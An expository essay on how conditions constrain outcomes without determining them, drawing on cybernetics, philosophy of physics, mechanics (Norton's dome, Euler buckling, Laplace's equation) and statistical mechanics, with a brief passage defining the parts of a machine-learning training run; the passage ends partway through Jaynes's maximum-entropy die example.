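# Constraints and determination: how conditions narrow outcomes without fixing them

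## What is the difference between constraining an outcome and determining it?

A constraint is a condition that rules out some of the things that could otherwise happen, or makes them less likely. A set of conditions determines an outcome when it rules out all the others. The rules of chess constrain every game without determining how it goes. But sometimes a player in check has only one legal move, and then the rules and the position together determine what she must play.

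Much of the vocabulary for this difference comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and animals, which provided a way to count the possibilities a condition leaves open. More recently, philosophers of physics have used constraints to describe what a law of nature does. Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, hold that laws govern the world by constraining what is physically possible, and that they can do this without producing later states from earlier ones.

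In everyday speech, people blur the difference when they say that genes determine height, or that training data determine what an AI model does, but mean only that these things matter a great deal.

### Counting what a condition removes

How much a condition rules out depends on the possibility space, which is the set of outcomes that were possible before the condition applied. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) gives the example of two soldiers held prisoner by different countries, who each send their wives the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoners choose between being well, slightly ill and seriously ill. The other permits only the one phrase. Although the messages are identical, the first wife learns something about her husband's health because he could have reported being ill, while the second learns only that her husband is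 alive.

There are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 ordered triples of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and they make up the possibility space. Requiring the three numbers to add up to 10 leaves 66 triples. If the first number is 0, the second can take 11 values; if the first is 1, the second can take 10, and so on down to a single value. The first two numbers fix the third, so the total is 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66. Requiring the first two numbers to be equal as well leaves six triples: (0,0,10), (1,1,8), (2,2,6), (3,3,4), (4,4,2) and (5,5,0). If the third number must also be 4, only (3,3,4) is left, and the conditions now determine the triple. Requiring a third number of 3 instead would leave no triples, because no two equal whole numbers add up to 7.

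Ashby uses the word "variety" for the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set, counted either directly or as a logarithm to base 2, in bits. A yes-or-no answer has a variety of 1 bit, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. The number of bits is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the actual outcome, if each question halves the remaining possibilities. When independent possibilities multiply, their bits add. Each of the three numbers has 3.46 bits, so the triple has three times that. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Constraint*, measure a constraint as the greatest possible variety minus the actual variety, or C = V<sub>max</sub> − V.

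| Conditions in force | Triples left | Bits left | Bits removed by the newest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number is from 0 to 10 | 1,331 | 10.4 | – |
| The sum is also 10 | 66 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| The first two are also equal | 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| The third is also 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| The third is 3 instead of 4 | 0 | undefined | – |

(Each figure is rounded separately, so the columns can differ by 0.1.) An outcome is determined at zero bits. The last row has no value in bits because zero has no logarithm. This is appropriate, since conditions that leave no possible outcome contradict one another and determine nothing.

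The requirement that reduced the count to one, "the third number is 4", is the same kind of condition as the others, and on its own it is weak, leaving 121 triples. Any two of the three requirements leave 6, 7 or 11 triples, depending on the pair. Only all three together leave a single triple, so determination is the limiting case of joint constraint and results from the whole set of conditions. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (Adlam, 2021) expresses the same idea in terms of sets, using a definition also given in *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (Adlam, 2021). Adlam takes a possible world to be a complete collection of particular facts, and a constraint to be the set of all such collections that satisfy it. Several constraints together leave the intersection of their sets. If the intersection has one member, the constraints determine everything that happens.

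Applying the conditions in a different order leaves the same outcomes but changes how much each condition appears to contribute. "The third number is 4" removes 3.5 bits if it comes first and 2.6 if it comes last. How much of an outcome one condition settles therefore depends on which others are already in force. A condition can even remove nothing. For example, once the sum is 10 and the first two numbers are equal, requiring an even third number excludes no triple, since 10 minus twice a whole number is always even.

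At the other extreme, a single condition can determine the outcome. Ashby imagines a squad of soldiers lining up. An order that no man stand next to someone who shares his birthday is a slight constraint, because it excludes few arrangements. An order that no man stand to the left of a taller one allows only one arrangement, provided that no two men have the same height.

### Degrees of freedom and level of description

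Counting outcomes stops being useful when quantities vary continuously, because infinitely many outcomes can then remain at every step but the last. The usual substitute is to count degrees of freedom, the number of independent quantities that can still vary. If the three numbers may be any real numbers between 0 and 10, the example starts with three degrees of freedom, and each of the three equations removes one, leaving none. Ashby applies the idea to a chair. A rigid object moving freely in space has six degrees of freedom, so four loose chair legs have 24 between them. Once the legs are joined, only six remain, and the positions of three legs determine the position of the fourth.

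The measure fits whole numbers less neatly, because 66 triples add up to 10, which is more than one free number would give (11) and fewer than two would (121). Moving to real numbers also resolves the case that failed. A triple can now have a sum of 10, a third number of 3 and first two numbers that are equal, and the only one that does is (3.5, 3.5, 3). Whether conditions contradict one another, determine an outcome or leave several possible depends on the possibility space as well as on the conditions.

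The number of possible outcomes also depends on the level of description, meaning how finely one tells outcomes apart. Ashby gives the example of a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close enough to tell the arms apart can distinguish 64 signals, while a distant observer who cannot tell them apart can distinguish only 36. Similarly, someone who sees three numbers but not their order starts with 286 possibilities instead of 1,331, and requiring a sum of 10 leaves 14 instead of 66.

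Whether conditions determine an outcome depends on how precisely the outcome is described. Suppose that the sum is 10 and the first two numbers are equal. Six triples meet these conditions, so the exact triple remains open, but the third number must be even because it is even in all six. A claim that something "determines the outcome" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conditions and the level of description.

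### Hard and soft constraints

Every condition so far has been a hard constraint, which each triple either passes or fails. A soft constraint changes the probabilities of the triples without excluding any. For example, if the six triples that remain after the second requirement start out equally probable, a soft constraint might raise the probability of (3,3,4) from one sixth to one half and lower each of the other five to one tenth. All six would still be possible, but a bet on (3,3,4) would be much more likely to win.

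This can also be measured in bits. Heylighen and Joslyn note that in a probabilistic setting entropy replaces variety, and information replaces constraint. Entropy is the sum H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each; when the outcomes are equally probable, it equals the plain count in bits. For the six triples, entropy starts at 2.58 bits and falls to 2.16, so the soft condition has removed about 0.4 bits without removing a single triple. If the favoured triple rises to 99 per cent and the others share the rest equally, about 0.1 bits remain. Entropy reaches zero only when one outcome has a probability of exactly one. Short of that, the outcome may be certain for practical purposes, but the conditions have not determined it.

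The calculation needed starting probabilities, which the hard conditions did not provide. Six triples remain, but giving each a one-in-six chance requires a further rule, called a measure, that assigns the weights. Adlam builds this gap into her account of laws. A probabilistic law, in her account, spreads probability over several constraints, while a deterministic law puts all of it on one. Either kind of law can require the world to lie within a certain set without prescribing any distribution inside that set, "not even the uniform distribution".

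### Open relative to which conditions?

When a set of conditions leaves an outcome open, something else may still settle it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer imagines a woman named Mary who stays outdoors a little longer one night because a bright blue star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would, since the star's light had not yet reached it. Even under deterministic laws, fixing what she does requires specifying the state, at that earlier time, of a sphere of space one light-month in radius. Similarly, the mere fact that someone tossed a coin leaves both heads and tails open, but Hoefer cites work by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery (2007) which found that a coin behaves identically from toss to toss when the starting conditions are precisely controlled.

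This sort of openness is compatible with a fully deterministic world. In *Laws of Physics*, Chen (2023) defines a theory as deterministic if any two worlds that its laws permit agree at all times whenever they agree at one time. The number example illustrates this if we read each triple as a history of three moments. If the only law is that the numbers add up to 10, then (1,2,7) and (1,3,6) are both possible histories. They agree at the first moment and differ afterwards, so the law is indeterministic. If a second law requires the first two numbers to be equal, six histories remain, and no two of them have the same number at any given moment. Anyone who knows the number at one moment can therefore work out the other two. Together the two laws are deterministic, but they permit six histories without fixing which one occurs.

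A further fact, such as the value 4 at the third moment, narrows the possible histories to one. In mechanics, such facts are usually initial or boundary conditions. If it were a law that the third number is 4, the laws alone would allow only one history. Chen reserves the term "strong determinism" for laws that permit exactly one possible world. Ordinary determinism is the weaker claim that the laws and the complete state of the world at some time together allow only one history.

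There may also be no missing condition. Adlam's example is a version of classical electromagnetism that treats the electromagnetic potentials (quantities that physicists normally regard as mathematical aids) as real. Many different arrangements of the potentials are then compatible with the laws and with everything outside a small region, and the theory assigns no probabilities to them. She calls such facts arbitrary to distinguish them from facts that are due to chance. Counting the remaining possibilities, such as the six triples, cannot show whether a further fact selects among them, chance does, or nothing does.

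Determination also differs from predictability. Whether someone can predict an outcome depends on what they can measure and compute, but conditions can determine an outcome that nobody is able to predict. The French mathematician Laplace treated the two as one when he described determinism in terms of a vast intelligence that could foresee the whole future if it knew every force and position. For finite agents like human beings, Hoefer considers them "simply not logically connected at all". His standard example is a ball on an idealised billiard table with no friction and a convex obstacle. Newton's laws and the ball's starting position and velocity determine its path. But each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences in direction, so any error in the initial measurement, however small, eventually ruins the forecast.

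Better instruments might not always help us predict a determined outcome. Adlam cites Clark and Butterfield (1987) for the possibility that the future depends on the present in a way that no procedure could effectively compute. Conversely, an undetermined outcome can be easy to predict, like the triple with a 99 per cent probability.

Prediction needs some constraint. In Ashby's example, an anti-aircraft gunner can aim ahead of an aircraft only because it cannot jump from one point in the sky to any other. The level of description also matters, as it did for determination. If an observer of Hoefer's billiard table records every 30 seconds only which quarter of the surface the ball is in, the record will look random. If the observer instead records the same ball's position ten times a second on a grid of two-centimetre squares, the sequence will be far from random.

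### The parts of a training run

Machine learning has its own names for the conditions that shape an outcome. A model is a function that turns inputs, such as images or text, into outputs, such as labels or more text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Its architecture is the fixed form that limits which functions those numbers can express. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a model specification as a class of functions from which training selects one. The training objective is the quantity that training reduces or increases, such as the average prediction error on the training data. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the parameters to do this. One example is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the error. The random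 seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. Developers also set aside some data that they don't use to adjust the parameters. In the standard workflow that *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) summarises, they split the data at random and use the held-out part to compare choices such as the architecture by trial and error. A further held-out set can then serve as a final test. Good results on this test are evidence that the model will do well on new data from the same source. A feature that was a good guide in training may become irrelevant or misleading on unfamiliar inputs from a different source, such as a hospital whose scanner produced none of the training images.

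## What do laws, boundary conditions and forces each settle in physics?

The conditions that shape an outcome are easier to separate in mechanics than in a training run. Newton's second law relates force to acceleration. Constraints limit where a body can go or how it can move, and applied forces such as gravity affect how it moves within those limits. Initial and boundary conditions supply the facts about a particular case that the law does not contain.

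### A bead on a wire

Specifying the position of a bead in a room takes three coordinates. If the bead is threaded on a stiff wire, one is enough. For a wire that forms a helix of radius a around a vertical axis, the shape gives the equations x = a cos(z/b) and y = a sin(z/b), where b sets how steeply the wire climbs, so the height z determines x and y. Each equation removes one degree of freedom. MIT OpenCourseWare's *A Review of Analytical Mechanics* gives another example, a pendulum that hangs from a weight sliding along a rail. In the vertical plane, the two masses have four coordinates between them. The rail fixes the weight's height and the rigid rod fixes the distance between the masses, which leaves only the weight's position along the rail and the angle of the rod.

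A wire keeps a bead on its path with a sideways push that physicists call a constraint force. A formula gives the strength of gravity in advance, but a constraint force has whatever strength keeps the bead on the wire. The online notes *Constrained Lagrangian Systems* treat this force as an unknown in the equations, with the value needed for the bead to obey Newton's laws and stay on the wire.

A frictionless wire can push only at right angles to itself. Work is force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, and a bead on a fixed wire never moves at right angles to the wire. The constraint force therefore does no work, so it turns the bead without changing its speed. This makes the motion easier to calculate. According to lecture notes from the University of Rhode Island, one can solve for the motion first and work out the constraint forces afterwards.

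The argument holds only if the wire stays still. If someone raises a horizontal wire at a steady speed, the bead rises with it, and the wire's upward push does work against gravity. To handle moving wires, physicists use "virtual" displacements, small imagined moves that the constraint allows when the wire is treated as fixed at a single instant. In those moves the bead only slides along the wire, so the constraint force does no work, and this is enough to derive the equations of motion.

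On the helix, gravity accelerates the bead down the wire at g sin α, where α is the slope. At a slope of 30 degrees, that is 4.9 metres per second squared everywhere on the wire. Many motions are still possible. After one second, a bead that starts from rest is 2.45 metres further down the wire, while a bead that starts uphill at 4.9 metres per second is 2.45 metres further up. Every possible motion has the form s = s<sub>0</sub> + v<sub>0</sub>t − ½(g sin α)t², where s is the distance up the wire, s<sub>0</sub> is the starting position and v<sub>0</sub> is the starting velocity. The wire fixes the curve, gravity fixes the acceleration along it, and the starting position and velocity determine which of the possible motions occurs.

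Some constraints work in one direction only. A particle that slides from rest at the top of a frictionless sphere can't enter the sphere, but it can leave the surface. MIT OpenCourseWare calculates where it leaves. At an angle θ from the top of a sphere of radius a, the particle has dropped a distance a(1 − cos θ), so conservation of energy gives v² = 2ga(1 − cos θ). To stay on the surface, it needs a net inward force of mv²/a. Gravity supplies mg cos θ, and the outward push of the surface, N, reduces this. Setting mg cos θ − N equal to mv²/a gives N = mg(3 cos θ − 2), which falls to zero when cos θ = 2/3, at about 48 degrees. Beyond that angle the sphere would have to pull the particle inwards, which it can't do, so the particle leaves the surface. The angle doesn't depend on the particle's mass or the sphere's radius.

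### Rolling without slipping

The wire limits the bead's position, but a constraint can also limit velocity. In *Mechanistic Causation and Constraints*, Winning distinguishes equations of motion, which describe how coordinates will change, from constraint equations, which describe limits on how they can change. A rolling body is much more limited in how it can move at each moment than in where it can end up.

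Four coordinates describe an upright disk of radius a, such as a coin rolling on a table without tipping over: the position (x, y) of its point of contact with the table, the direction θ it faces, and the angle φ through which it has turned about its own axis. If the disk doesn't slip, it advances by the length of rim that passes over the table and never moves sideways. In symbols, with MIT OpenCourseWare's choice of angles, dx = a sin θ dφ and dy = −a cos θ dφ. These two conditions leave the disk two independent ways to move at any instant, swiveling on the spot and rolling.

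The disk can reach every combination of its four coordinates, although counting as we did for the bead would suggest that two conditions leave only a two-dimensional set of possible positions. It can roll straight to any spot and swivel to face any direction. If the wrong point of its rim is then on the table, it can roll once around a circle of radius R. This returns it to the same spot, facing the same way, but turned about its axis through a further 2πR/a radians. Since R can take any value, so can the final angle. Drivers use the same freedom when they parallel park, because a car that can't move directly sideways can still end up further to one side after a series of forward and backward moves.

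Physicists call a constraint holonomic if they can write it as an equation relating the coordinates and possibly time. The wire imposes a holonomic constraint. Rolling along a fixed straight line is also holonomic, because the condition on velocity integrates to x = aφ + constant, so the distance travelled fixes the angle. When the disk is free to change direction, no such equation exists, and the constraint is non-holonomic. The disk then has four independent coordinates but only two independent velocities, so its number of degrees of freedom depends on whether one counts coordinates or velocities.

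### When boundary values determine the solution

More than one kind of fact can select a single motion. Ismael, in *Causal Content and Global Laws*, quotes a 1913 passage in which Bertrand Russell described two kinds that would do for gravitating bodies, "the configuration and velocities at one instant, or the configurations at two instants", though these are less alike than they seem.

A mass on a frictionless spring shows how initial conditions differ from boundary conditions. In suitable units, its position y obeys the law y″ = −y, where y″ is the acceleration, so the spring always pulls the mass back towards the centre. Every solution has the form y = A cos t + B sin t. The position and velocity at time zero always determine A and B, since A = y(0) and B = y′(0), but the positions at two different times determine them only in some cases.

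| Facts added to y″ = −y | Solutions |
|---|---|
| y(0) = 0 and y′(0) = 1 | one: y = sin t |
| y(0) = 0 and y(π/2) = 1 | one: y = sin t |
| y(0) = 0 and y(π) = 0 | infinitely many: y = B sin t for every B |
| y(0) = 0 and y(π) = 1 | none |

In each row, y(0) = 0 makes A zero and leaves y = B sin t. At time π/2 the sine is 1, so the position then equals B. At time π the sine is 0, so a mass that starts at the centre is back there after half a cycle, however far it swung. The condition y(π) = 0 therefore adds nothing to the law and the starting position, and y(π) = 1 contradicts them. All four rows add two conditions to the same law, so counting the conditions isn't enough to tell whether they determine the motion.

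A similar gap occurs with bodies moving under gravity. If an astronomer knows only that a planet was at one point and later at a point on exactly the opposite side of its star, those two positions don't determine the plane of the orbit, because rotating the whole orbit about the line through them gives another orbit that passes through both points at the same times.

Boundary conditions in space can fix an outcome completely. Suppose someone keeps each part of a metal plate's edge at a constant temperature, with some parts warmer than others. Once the flow of heat is steady, the temperature u inside the plate obeys Laplace's equation, ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0. Finding u from its values on the edge is called the Dirichlet problem. If the edge is reasonably smooth and the temperature varies continuously along it, the problem has exactly one solution, so the temperatures on the edge determine the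 temperature at every point inside.

Under Laplace's equation, the temperature at any interior point equals the average around any circle centred on it, as long as the circle and everything inside it lie within the plate. The interior therefore can't contain an isolated hot or cold spot, and the highest and lowest temperatures must occur on the edge. If two solutions have the same edge temperatures, their difference also obeys Laplace's equation and is zero all the way around the edge. The highest and lowest values of that difference must then both be zero, so the two solutions are identical.

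Laplace's equation does not determine the temperatures at the plate's edge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built an argument about machines and organisms on this independence of boundary conditions from laws. The kind of boundary condition also matters. Fixing the heat flow through the edge, instead of its temperature, determines only the temperature differences within the plate, because raising every temperature by the same amount gives another solution. If more heat enters than leaves, no steady solution exists.

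Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed that a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data, so that a sufficiently small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. The Dirichlet problem meets all three conditions. If an engineer misreads the edge temperatures by at most one degree, her calculated interior temperatures will be off by at most one degree, because the error itself obeys Laplace's equation and is largest on the edge.

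Hadamard also showed how continuity can fail when the other two requirements hold. Suppose an engineer knows the temperature and its gradient along the straight edge y = 0 of a plate, and nothing about the other edges. If the temperature there is zero and the gradient is (1/n) sin nx, the solution is u = (1/n²) sin(nx) sinh(ny). With n = 100, the gradient differs from zero by at most 0.01, but the solution reaches more than 10<sup>39</sup> at a distance of 1 from the edge. Exact data would determine the temperature inside, but no real measurement is accurate enough to find it.

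Even a well-posed problem can magnify errors. If an observer records the spring's position at time 3.1 instead of π, the sine is about 0.042 rather than zero, so the two positions fix B. But an error of 0.01 in the second position changes B by about 0.24.

### Norton's dome

An initial position and velocity usually give Newton's second law a unique solution. *The Dome* (Norton, 2008) describes an exception. A point mass rests at the top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by h = (2/3g)r<sup>3/2</sup>. The force along the surface on a unit mass is g(dh/dr) = √r, so Newton's second law becomes r″ = √r.

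One solution is r = 0 at all times, where the mass stays at the only point with zero force. Substituting r = kt<sup>n</sup> to find others gives kn(n − 1)t<sup>n−2</sup> on the left side and √k t<sup>n/2</sup> on the right. The powers match only if n = 4, and the coefficients then match if 12k = √k, which gives k = 1/144. Since the law is the same at all times, the mass can also sit at the top until any time T and then follow r = (t − T)<sup>4</sup>/144. Its acceleration after T is (t − T)²/12, which equals √r. At T itself the position, velocity and acceleration are all zero, so rest and motion join smoothly and the law holds at every moment. In metres and seconds, a mass that leaves takes about three and a half seconds to slide the first metre.

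Nothing pushes the mass at time T. Norton points out that T is the last moment of rest and that there is no first moment of motion, so there is no moment at which a cause would have had to act to start the motion. Newton's law and the initial state do not determine T or the direction of the slide.

They don't supply probabilities either. Norton accepts in his earlier web page on the dome that the symmetry of the surface makes it natural to treat all directions as equally likely. But no probability distribution can make departure equally likely in every second of an infinite future, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one. A constant chance of departure per second would give a proper distribution, but someone would have to invent the rate, since nothing about the dome or the mass fixes it.

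The page also gives an argument that makes the motion less surprising. A mass pushed up from the rim towards the top slides back if the push is too weak and goes over if it is too strong. A push of the right strength between these brings it to a halt exactly at the top, where it can then remain. Newton's laws permit the reverse of any such motion, and in the reverse of this one the mass rests at the top and then slides off. The argument fails for a hemisphere because the mass would take infinitely long to reach the top.

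The two surfaces differ in whether they satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which requires the force to change by no more than some fixed multiple of the change in position. Near the top of a hemisphere, the force is roughly proportional to r, the distance from the top, so the condition holds. If r is exactly zero at the start, proportional growth keeps it at zero. On Norton's dome, the ratio of force to distance is √r/r, which is 100 at r = 0.0001 and 10,000 at r = 0.00000001. The ratio keeps growing as r shrinks, so no fixed multiple is large enough. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (Vanpoucke and Wenmackers, 2020) describes a whole family of such shapes, due to the philosopher David Malament, that includes Norton's dome.

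One reply is that Newtonian mechanics should exclude forces of this kind. Korolev (2007), in *Indeterminism, Asymptotic Reasoning, and Time Irreversibility in Classical Physics*, attributes the extra solutions to the violation of the Lipschitz condition and argues that physicists often overlook its importance. Norton objects that the condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary, so making it a law could rule out systems that have unique solutions without it. He also thinks it is a mistake to read determinism into the theory just because people expected it. According to van Strien (2014), in *The Norton Dome and the Nineteenth Century Foundations of Determinism*, nineteenth-century physicists mostly treated determinism as a presupposition of a theory, so equations with more than one solution did not necessarily count against determinism.

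Others reply that the dome is unphysical because it has infinite curvature at the top and must be perfectly rigid, and because the mass has no size. Norton agrees that nobody could build it, if only because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing a mass exactly at the top and exactly at rest. But he offers it as a test of what Newtonian theory implies, and textbooks on the theory routinely use point masses, frictionless surfaces and tables with perfectly sharp edges, which are less smooth than the top of his dome.

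Spontaneous motion on Norton's dome depends on treating the mass as a point. *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) replaces the point with a rigid ball of radius ρ and proves that the ball can't leave the top spontaneously, however small ρ is. Because the ball can't penetrate the dome, its centre always stays at least ρ from the point at the top. After moving a distance q, the centre can therefore have dropped by at most about q²/(2ρ). For very small q, this is far less than the drop of a point mass, which grows as q^(3/2). The ball gains so little speed from this drop that leaving the top would take an infinite time, as on the hemisphere.

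This answers the objection about idealisation more precisely than calling the dome unphysical does. Norton's claim about point masses still stands, but it doesn't extend to any ball, even on a perfectly shaped dome. Chen and Kuo don't claim to have proved classical mechanics deterministic in general, and their proof doesn't cover every body with a sharp tip. They also note that the ball's rest is unstable. If a ball of radius one centimetre starts slightly off-centre, its displacement soon doubles about every 0.02 seconds while it is still very close to the top. A real ball would therefore roll off quickly, and some slight displacement, tilt or vibration would settle its direction.

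### Buckling and convection

A column under load behaves similarly. If you stand a steel ruler on end and press down on it, it stays straight at first, then suddenly bows to one side. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which this happens.

Take a column of length L whose ends can pivot but can't move sideways. Suppose it has bent slightly, so that at height x its centre line is a distance y to one side. The load P tends to bend it further, in proportion to y. The column resists in proportion to its curvature, y″, and to its stiffness EI, where E is the material's stiffness and I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. The two effects balance when EI y″ = −Py. This is the spring equation again, with height in place of time, and the pivots add the boundary conditions y(0) = 0 and y(L) = 0.

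The solutions that start at zero are y = B sin(x√(P/EI)). Under a light load, the sine has not returned to zero by the top of the column, so B must be zero and the column is straight. The sine first returns to zero at the top when L√(P/EI) = π, or P = π²EI/L². At that load, every value of B satisfies the conditions, as in the third row of the table. Above that load, the straight column is still a solution but is unstable. An exact treatment of the curvature also gives bent shapes, and the load determines how far they bend.

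For a steel ruler 30 centimetres long, 25 millimetres wide and one millimetre thick, the critical load is about 46 newtons, roughly the weight of 4.7 kilograms. A ruler twice as long buckles under a quarter of this load. Clamping both ends of either ruler so that they can't pivot quadruples its critical load.

None of these quantities favours a direction. The ruler bends far more easily across its thickness than across its width, so it can bow in one of two directions, leaving one bit undetermined. A round rod can bow in any direction around its axis. The same conditions therefore determine the critical load but not the direction. According to its equations, a perfectly straight column under a perfectly central load would stay balanced in the unstable straight position if nothing disturbed it, like Chen and Kuo's ball, rather than bow in a random direction.

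Real columns have imperfections, and the load magnifies them. If an unloaded column bows slightly, so that its middle is displaced by a distance d, a load P increases the displacement to about d/(1 − P/P<sub>c</sub>), where P<sub>c</sub> is the critical load. A displacement of 0.1 millimetres becomes 0.2 millimetres at half the critical load, one millimetre at 90 per cent and ten millimetres at 99 per cent. The bow always grows towards the side on which it began. An imperfection too small to see can therefore determine which way the column bends, while the critical load remains a good guide to when the bending becomes severe.

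Some structures are more sensitive to imperfections. Slight dents can make a thin-walled cylinder, such as a drinks can, collapse under a small fraction of its ideal critical load. The dents then help determine both where the wall gives way and at what load.

A shallow layer of liquid heated from below also starts to circulate at a definite threshold. The warm liquid at the bottom is lighter than the liquid above it and tends to rise, but viscosity slows it down and conduction evens out the temperature. Physicists compare these effects using the Rayleigh number, gαΔTd³/νκ. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α measures how much the liquid expands when heated, ΔT is the temperature difference between the bottom and the top, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads by conduction. In a wide layer between two rigid plates, the liquid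 stays still until this number reaches about 1,708. For water at room temperature, that requires a temperature difference of about one degree in a layer five millimetres deep, and one eighth of that in a layer twice as deep.

Just above the threshold, the liquid typically circulates in parallel rolls about as wide as the layer is deep. Liquid rises between one pair of neighbouring rolls and sinks between the next, so neighbours turn in opposite directions. In a symmetrical box, reversing every roll gives an equally good solution that carries the same amount of heat. The temperature difference and the properties of the liquid determine when the circulation begins, but not which way any particular roll turns. A slightly warmer side wall can settle the direction, because the liquid beside it rises first and each roll then sets the direction of the next. If no such imperfection is strong enough,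 small disturbances present when the circulation begins can settle the direction, which may then differ each time the experiment is repeated.

Someone pressing on the ruler can find out which kind of imperfection determines the direction in which it buckles. Suppose it buckles to the left every time. She can turn it around, so that its left face is now on the right, and press again. If it now buckles to the right, the ruler itself probably has a slight bow. If it still buckles to the left, she is probably pressing off-centre. If the direction varies from one attempt to the next, it depends on differences between her presses that are too small for her to notice.

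## When can an outcome be predicted although the constraints leave it open?

We can predict that a thousand tosses of a fair coin will produce roughly 500 heads, even though we cannot reliably predict any single toss. The exact sequence remains open, but the prediction works because nearly all possible sequences contain about half heads.

### Tossing many coins

Ten tosses can produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 sequences of heads and tails, all equally probable if the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Of these, 210 contain four heads, 252 contain five and 210 contain six. The share of heads is from 40 to 60 per cent in 672 of the 1,024 sequences, or about 66 per cent. For 100 tosses, about 96.5 per cent of sequences fall within that range. For 1,000 tosses, fewer than one in a billion sequences fall outside it.

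The share of heads in many tosses of a fair coin can be predicted, even though the exact sequence gets harder to guess with each toss. A hundred tosses have about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, all equally probable. Getting 100 heads would still be astonishing, because only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 10<sup>29</sup> have 50. In n tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√n), which is five percentage points for 100 tosses and 1.6 for 1,000. Because this difference shrinks as n grows, any fixed range around one half includes nearly all the sequences once n is large enough.

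The prediction that between 40 and 60 per cent of 100 coin tosses will land heads depends on giving every sequence of tosses equal weight. If the coin is bent and lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the same sequences are possible, and the same proportion of them contain between 40 and 60 per cent heads. But the share of heads now falls in that range only about 2 per cent of the time. The constraint that each toss must land heads or tails yields no probabilities without a measure, which assigns a weight to each sequence.

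### Molecules and pressure

The microstate of a gas is the position and momentum of every molecule. Its macrostate is a coarser description, such as how many molecules are in each half of the box, and each macrostate includes a vast number of microstates. *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior* (2021) compares two macrostates of a gas with N molecules, one with all the molecules in the left half and one with the fraction in the left half within 10<sup>−10</sup> of one half. The first has about 2<sup>−N</sup> times the volume of the second in the space of possible microstates. For N = 100, that ratio would be the probability of 100 heads in a row, but a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, which makes the ratio far smaller.

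Pressure is predictable for the same reason. It is the force per unit area that molecules exert when they hit the wall. They hit it at different speeds and angles, but in ordinary air roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> of them hit each square centimetre every second, so the total force hardly varies. An engineer can calculate the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules without knowing where any molecule is.

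Physicists call a property typical if all but a tiny fraction of possible states have it. *The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) writes this as μ(A) = 1 − ε, where A is the set of states with the property, μ is a measure and ε is very small. Ludwig Boltzmann defined equilibrium as the typical macrostate. *Typicality of thermal equilibrium and thermalization in isolated macroscopic quantum systems* (2015) similarly postulates that thermal equilibrium is the collection of properties that the overwhelming majority of states share. On this view, nobody has to show that a gas passes through all its microstates, a process that would take far longer than any experiment. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) extends the idea to large quantum systems, where most states in a narrow energy range give almost identical values for large-scale quantities.

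The prediction is less accurate at a finer level of description. A cube of air ten nanometres across contains about 25 molecules on average, and the number typically varies by about five, or 20 per cent.

It also needs a measure, as the coins did. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) examines why volume in the space of microstates should be the right measure. A common answer is that a set of microstates keeps the same volume as it evolves under the laws of mechanics, but other measures have this property too. In *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014), van Enk argues that classical physics doesn't determine the measure but quantum mechanics does, because it specifies how to count the states at a given energy. Giving each state equal probability is still a further assumption, though experiments have confirmed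 its predictions many times.

### A die with an average of 4.5

Equal weights seem less natural when the evidence already favours some outcomes. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1957) proposed a method for such cases in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, describes it as using the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the evidence.

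In lectures in 1962, Jaynes illustrated the method with a die that someone has tossed very many times. The tosses averaged 4.5, whereas those of a fair die would average about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

The six probabilities must add up to 1, and the average must be 4.5, so P<sub>1</sub> + 2P<sub>2</sub> + … + 6P<sub>6</sub> = 4.5. Two equations for six unknowns leave four degrees of freedom. For example, both equations hold for a die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, and for a die that shows a six 70 per cent of the time and a one 30 per cent of the time.

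The next step is to find the distribution that satisfies both equations and has the greatest entropy, H = −Σ P<sub>n</sub> log P<sub>n</sub>. Imagine taking a tiny probability ε from face 1 and another ε from face 3, and giving 2ε to face 2. The total and the average stay the same. If the entropy is already at its maximum, neither this change nor its reverse can increase it, which requires 2 log P<sub>2</sub> = log P<sub>1</sub> + log P<sub>3</sub>. It follows that P<sub>2</sub>/P<sub>1</sub> = P<sub>3</sub>/P<sub>2</sub>. The same argument works for faces 2, 3 and 4, and so on, so each probability is the same multiple of the one before. The usual way to write this is

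P<sub>n</sub> = e<sup>−λn</sup>/Z, where Z = e<sup>−λ</sup> + e<sup>−2λ</sup> + … + e<sup>−6λ</sup>.

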